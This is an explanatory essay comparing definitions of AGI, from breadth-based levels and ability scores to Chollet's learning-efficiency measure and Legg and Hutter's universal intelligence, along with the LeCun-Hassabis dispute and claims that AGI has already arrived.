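The systems that produced the proofs of autumn 2026 can solve very hard problems, but whether that brings AGI closer depends on what "general" means. A system could be general because it does many kinds of task, because it learns new tasks quickly, or because it would succeed in any environment. Ye and colleagues used the word for a model that acquires skills its training did not teach. A system can be general in one of these senses and narrow in the rest, so the evidence has to be checked against each.

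### Doing many kinds of task

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition sets a standard for results without specifying how a system must achieve them. Because "systems" is plural, a thousand specialised programs could arguably satisfy the definition together, even if none of them was general. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, object that nobody could check whether a system met the definition, because the list of tasks to test would keep growing.

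OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly also considered a financial threshold of $100 billion in profit. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) rejects this kind of measure because narrow technologies such as the iPhone can also earn billions.

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a more detailed scheme in *Levels of AGI* (2023). They place systems on a grid by performance (how well a system does a task compared with people) and generality (the range of tasks it does that well). *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the grid, in which a general system handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

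| Level | Performance required |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better |
| 2. Competent | Better than 50% of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | Better than 90% |
| 4. Virtuoso | Better than 99% |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone |

AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, is a level 4 narrow system. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) rates the AI systems of about 2024 as only Emerging AGI under this scheme.

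A general system has to meet the threshold on most tasks, but "most" is open to interpretation. If it means more than half, a system that outperformed 99% of skilled adults on 51 tasks out of 100 and failed the other 49 would be a Virtuoso AGI. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised the grid for treating every system as either narrow or general, and proposed five degrees of generality instead.

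Morris and colleagues also judge systems by what they can do rather than how they do it. On this view, whether a model adds with one formula or a bag of heuristics matters only when it affects the answers, which it often does, for example when the numbers get longer.

### Ten abilities, ten points each

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI with mental abilities at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. They took their list of ten abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from over a century of human test scores. Each ability counts for 10% of the total score, and 100% means AGI.

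| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing and speech | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

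On-the-spot reasoning means solving new problems without relying only on habits learned earlier, so it is closest to what Ye and colleagues were studying. GPT-5 earned full marks for deduction, planning and reasoning about other people's beliefs, but only half marks for working out a rule from examples. It earned no marks for adaptation. The adaptation test is a card-sorting game in which the player must infer an unstated rule from being told "right" or "wrong".

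The total depends heavily on how you combine the ability scores. Adding them up gives GPT-5 57%, but multiplying them, or counting only the weakest, would give it zero because it couldn't store long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system that scored 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend reporting the score for each ability as well. They also point out that developers can hide a weakness, for instance by putting a huge amount of text in the prompt to make up for a model's inability to remember anything between conversations.

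Hendrycks and colleagues do not seem to have published a score for any model after GPT-5, so these figures are well out of date. Adam Khoja, one of the colleagues, gives a 50% chance that some system will score at least 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), Khoja and Hiscott expect most of the remaining progress to come from ordinary research and engineering. Google DeepMind has since proposed its own list of human cognitive abilities in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), where it criticizes existing tests for lacking solid comparisons with people.

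The evidence for breadth in current models is stronger than the evidence for any other kind of generality. OpenAI's systems have solved open problems in many parts of mathematics and computer science, as well as research calculations in physics. The same technology writes software and answers questions in dozens of languages. But breadth doesn't show that a model has general procedures, because developers can achieve it by training on more subjects. The poor results on judging research proposals suggest that this breadth is also uneven.

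### Learning new skills efficiently

François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill is the wrong thing to measure, because developers can buy as much of it as they like with enough training data. He defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". His full formula averages over tasks and ways of learning them, but its core is a ratio:

generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

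Generalisation difficulty is how far the test goes beyond what the learner has practised. Priors are the relevant knowledge the learner started with, and experience is the relevant information it has received since. Suppose two programs with the same built-in knowledge reach the same standard at a new card game, one after 10 games and the other after 10,000. They are equally skilled at the game, but the one that needed 10 games is far more intelligent by this measure.

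Chollet also distinguishes grades of generalisation.

| Grade | What the system can handle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only cases its designers have fully worked out | A program that has calculated every tic-tac-toe position |
| Local | New cases of a familiar task | A classifier that sorts new photographs of cats and dogs |
| Broad | Unforeseen situations across a wide range of related tasks | A robot that can make coffee in any kitchen |
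| Extreme | New tasks with only abstract similarities to earlier ones | A person |

The iGSM model's success on longer problems is local generalisation. Davis made much the same point with the comparison to an image classifier. GPT-5.4's work in strange programming languages comes closer to broad generalisation, because the model found its own way of turning an unfamiliar task into a familiar one.

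The new proofs are harder to classify. Chollet separates problems that are new to a system from problems that are also new to its developers. Nobody had solved the problems in these proofs before, but the developers knew their systems would face hard mathematics, so they could train the systems for it. A better test of broad generalisation would use a kind of task that the developers had not prepared for.

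Models still need far more text than people do. According to one estimate (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026), a person hears or reads about 200 million tokens by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, at least 50,000 times as many. Deaf people who communicate by signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million tokens and are just as intelligent.

Larger models learn more from each token, so one might hope to close the gap by making them bigger. The essay points out a difficulty, which is that scaling laws have separate terms for weights and data. In the formula that Arora and Goyal used, the data term for 200 million tokens is

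410.7 / 200,000,000^0.28 ≈ 1.95

Adding the unavoidable 1.61 gives even an infinitely large model a penalty of about 3.56. A model with only a billion weights has a penalty of 2.50 after training on 20 billion tokens. The formula comes from one way of training transformers, so a different design might do better, but increasing size alone probably won't be enough.

The comparison with people isn't entirely fair. People learn from years of seeing and handling things as well as from text, and evolution gave them priors that a new network lacks. A pretrained model can also learn some things quickly, as GPT-4 did when a few worked examples greatly improved its addition in base 9. But Chollet's ratio counts everything relevant that a system learned or inherited beforehand, including a model's pretraining.

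Even some people who think AGI could come soon see learning as a weakness of current models. Fortune (2026) reported that in January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gave a 50% chance of AGI within the decade but thought it might take one or two more breakthroughs. The gaps he listed included the way models learn.

### Succeeding in every computable environment

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed the widest definition of all in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They start from the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, then make the range as wide as they can:

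Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every μ in E

The symbols have these meanings:

- **π** is the agent, such as a person or a program, and Υ(π) is its intelligence.
- **E** is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate, provided that the total reward on offer is limited.
- **μ** is one of those environments. It could be a game of chess or a maze.
- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
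- **K(μ)** is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.

The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simple environments more weight. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million. If these were the only two environments and rewards ranged from 0 to 1, an agent that scored 0.9 in the simple one and 0 in the complex one would total about 0.00088. An agent that scored 0.5 in the simple one and 1 in the complex one would total about 0.00049, so it would rank lower.

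Environments can include chance, because Legg and Hutter require only that the probabilities be computable. For example, a program can compute the probability that a coin lands heads, even though it has no rule for working out the results of a particular series of tosses.

Nobody can calculate Υ for a real system, because the sum has infinitely many terms and no program can compute K in every case. If one could, a short program could use it to find and print the first string with a complexity above a million bits. But that short program would be a description of the string far shorter than a million bits, which is a contradiction. The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure length.

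*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) acknowledges that the definition is unsuitable for testing real agents directly, and proposes approximating it with a sample of environments. Tests like this could compare simple learning programs, but none of the evidence about language models comes close to covering every computable environment. Legg himself now uses a more modest standard in his forecasts. He has predicted that "minimal AGI", meaning agents that can handle many human cognitive tasks, could arrive as early as 2028.

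### Acquiring skills that training did not teach

Ye and colleagues use "general" in yet another sense, to describe where a skill came from. A model can have a general skill in this sense without doing many tasks or learning quickly. The table compares the iGSM model with two imaginary systems.

| System | Range of tasks | Learning | Untaught skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model trained separately on 1,000 office tasks | Wide | Slow, with full training for each task | None |
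| A program that picks up any card game in five hands | Card games only | Very fast | None |
| The iGSM model | One kind of word problem | Slow | Finds dependencies the answer doesn't need |

The office model might automate a lot of work and do well on a breadth test, but it could do nothing its developers hadn't trained it to do. The iGSM model is narrow by almost any standard. It also learned very inefficiently, training on about 39 billion tokens, nearly 200 times as much language as a person takes in by adulthood, to master one kind of problem.

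An untaught skill could still matter for AGI if it made later learning easier. For all-pair dependency to matter in this way, the model would have to use it in its behaviour, apply it to a different task after little training, and acquire similar skills in other domains.

Researchers could test whether the model uses the skill by changing its activations so that one quantity no longer appears to depend on another, then checking whether its solutions change to match. Othello-GPT passed a similar test, but nobody seems to have tried one on an iGSM model.

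Applying the skill to a different task is a harder requirement. For example, researchers could keep the school problem but ask which quantities would change if each dance studio had one more daypack. A model that already knew the dependencies would only have to learn what the new question meant. If it needed 200 examples to learn the task and a comparison model needed 20,000, the skill would probably have carried over.

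The comparison model would have to be just as good at ordinary iGSM problems, or its slower learning might only reflect weaker training. Researchers could train many models, pick those with similar scores, and see whether the ones with more accurate probes learn the new task faster. Vafa and colleagues' transformer shows why this test is needed, because it predicted orbits almost perfectly but did badly on forces.

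There is some evidence of untaught skills in several domains. Othello-GPT tracked discs that did not affect the next move, and the small transformers that Wang and colleagues studied inferred ages they had never seen. These results suggest that next-token training often teaches models more than the immediate task requires. But they come from separate models, each trained on a narrow kind of data. For a skill to be general in the ordinary sense, a single model would have to trace dependencies in word problems, computer programs and family trees, including in some domains where training had never rewarded it for doing so.

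Claude 3.5 Haiku reused its feature for adding 6 and 9 when predicting a year in a journal citation, which is the kind of reuse we would expect from a general skill. However, addition helps a model predict both sums and citations, so training may have rewarded using it for both.

If an untaught skill met all these conditions, it would also count towards other kinds of generality. The model would need less practice on later tasks, as Chollet's definition requires, and could do more tasks as a result. This is probably the best argument for Ye and colleagues' suggestion about the "G in AGI". So far, they have shown only that the skill exists in one domain.

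### Can any system be good at everything?

Some researchers doubt that anything could be truly general. They often cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Under this theorem, no method of learning or searching does better than any other when performance is averaged over all possible problems.

Suppose someone has watched a lamp for three nights and has to predict whether it will be on or off on the fourth. The four nights have 16 possible patterns. Predicting the same state as on the third night is right in eight of them, and so is predicting the opposite. If all 16 patterns are equally likely, no rule can do better than a coin toss.

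The usual reply is that the possibilities aren't equally likely, because the world has structure. Lamps tend to stay on or follow a routine, and a learner that expects regular patterns will do better than one that doesn't. Legg and Hutter similarly argued that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure of intelligence, because the theorem gives every problem equal weight and their measure gives more weight to simple environments.

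This answers the claim that no learner can be better than another, but it also means that a learner does well only because its assumptions suit the problems it faces. Its generality is therefore always relative to some range of problems. We can still call a system general if that range covers most of the problems found in the world, or most of the ones people care about.

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that if a system divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks, each task gets practically nothing, while a specialist can use all its energy on one. This assumes that tasks can't share resources. The network that learned to add modulo 113 used one circuit for all 12,769 sums, and learning each separately would have been wasteful. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks can help when the tasks share structure, but note that it can hurt when they compete for the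 same weights. How much a system loses by being general therefore depends on how much its tasks have in common, which has to be found by experiment.

### LeCun against Hassabis

In December 2025, Yann LeCun, then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, called general intelligence "complete BS" on a podcast. He said people seem general only because they can't imagine the problems beyond them: "we're general in all of the problems that we can imagine" (quoted in Fast Company, 2025). His main example was chess, which people play poorly compared with computers because they can't remember and search enough positions.

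Mathematics gives LeCun's claim some support. A rule that turns the answers to 100 yes-or-no questions into a single yes or no has about 10^30 possible inputs. Almost all such rules have no pattern, so using one requires storing about 10^30 separate answers. No brain could do that, so people can learn only a tiny fraction of these rules.

Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He agreed that any finite system must specialise to some extent in the kinds of problem it learns from. But he argued that brains and large AI models are approximately Turing machines, which are idealised computers, and so could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also thought it remarkable that people had invented chess and airliners with brains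 that evolved for hunting and gathering.

Inventing chess is a good example of generality in Hassabis's sense, because evolution can't have prepared anyone for it. It also counters LeCun's example, because playing worse than a computer doesn't show that a person can't learn an unfamiliar game. The patternless rules are also a weak objection, because no specialised machine could store them and few people would want it to.

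The argument about Turing machines is weaker. A cheap home computer with unlimited memory could run any program too, but nobody would call it intelligent for that reason. A machine that can run any program also can't necessarily discover the right one from experience. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran adds, in the Daily Nous discussion *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, that a universal machine usually runs a program much more slowly than a machine built for it. If intelligence includes acting in time, the universal machine may be less intelligent.

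LeCun developed his position in the February 2026 paper with Goldfeder and colleagues. They reply to Hassabis that what a brain could do with unlimited time and memory is irrelevant, because people have neither. They propose the goal of "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", meaning AI that can learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and can learn useful tasks people can't. They would measure progress by how quickly a system learns new skills. They note that this is close to Chollet's definition, but they object to calling it general and to using human performance as the benchmark.

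Their best evidence for specialisation is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system designed only to predict the shapes of proteins. They doubt that a system built both to predict protein shapes and to fold laundry would match the best specialist at either. The new proofs provide some evidence for generality, because the internal Claude model that found the 3-SAT algorithm came from a family of general-purpose language models. But developers may have trained it heavily on mathematics, which would itself be specialisation.

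Hassabis and LeCun disagree less than the insults suggest. Hassabis accepts that every real system specialises, and LeCun and his co-authors want AI that can adapt to a very wide range of useful tasks. They disagree mostly about whether to call that "general" and whether today's language models are the way to build it.

### Has AGI already arrived?

Two months after that exchange, four researchers at the University of California San Diego argued in *Nature* that AI already has general intelligence (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*). They begin by informally defining a generally intelligent system as one that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can do. They set aside doubts like LeCun's and assume that people have general intelligence.

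Their main argument is that fairness requires judging AI by the same standard as people. We judge other people's intelligence from their conversation and how they solve problems, without looking inside their heads, and no single test is decisive. By that standard, they say, the evidence for AI's intelligence is already stronger than what we require of an individual person.

They use this standard to answer several objections. A system that answers questions only when asked can still be intelligent, like the Oracle of Delphi, so AI doesn't need goals of its own. Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not reduce his intelligence, so AI doesn't need to move. AI can also need more data than people do and still be as intelligent, because a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level plays as well as one who took a year. That last answer works if intelligence means what a system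 can do now, but not if it means how efficiently a system learns, as Chollet argues.

Another objection is that the same behaviour can come from very different processes. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, writing on Daily Nous, gives the example of an enormous look-up table that stores a suitable reply to every possible message. It would behave exactly like an intelligent person, but only its makers would be intelligent. He argues that we infer intelligence from other people's behaviour partly because we know they are built like us, so treating a machine differently isn't biased.

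The look-up table shows that behaviour doesn't by definition guarantee intelligence. But real models aren't look-up tables, because researchers have found working procedures inside some of them, and no table could have contained the new proofs. Maudlin's point is a good reason to examine how models work, and researchers who have done so have found some general procedures and many narrow ones.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that AGI originally meant flexible, reliable competence in new situations, and that success on benchmarks doesn't establish such competence. They also describe an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to hold back while the models gave confident answers. A test that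 covered only the clear cases would have missed this difference.

Later results have weakened some of their other evidence. They dismissed AI solutions to open mathematical problems as rapid recombination of existing techniques, in some cases on problems that had stayed open because few people had worked on them. But AI has since solved the Exponential Time Hypothesis and the Riemann hypothesis, which many experts had studied closely, though recombination may still explain much of how it did so. Their complaint about reliability is stronger, because a list of solved problems doesn't show how often a system fails.

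Chen and colleagues also change their standard during the argument, as Daniel Story pointed out in the Daily Nous discussion. Their definition refers to human cognitive tasks, but they call it a bias towards humans when critics mention tasks that involve controlling a body. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog reply, similarly objects that they slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if the two were the same.

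The words "almost all" in Chen and colleagues' definition leave room for them to disagree with Hendrycks and colleagues even about the same model. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, a weakness that Hendrycks and colleagues consider perhaps the most significant obstacle to AGI. David Duffy, another contributor to the discussion, compares it to Korsakoff's syndrome, a disorder in which people have great difficulty forming new memories, and says that such a deficit doesn't mean someone lacks general intelligence. Most of us would agree about the person, but someone who forgot each day's work overnight could not hold most jobs. An AI system with the same deficit might therefore be generally intelligent by Chen and colleagues' definition and still fall far short of OpenAI's.
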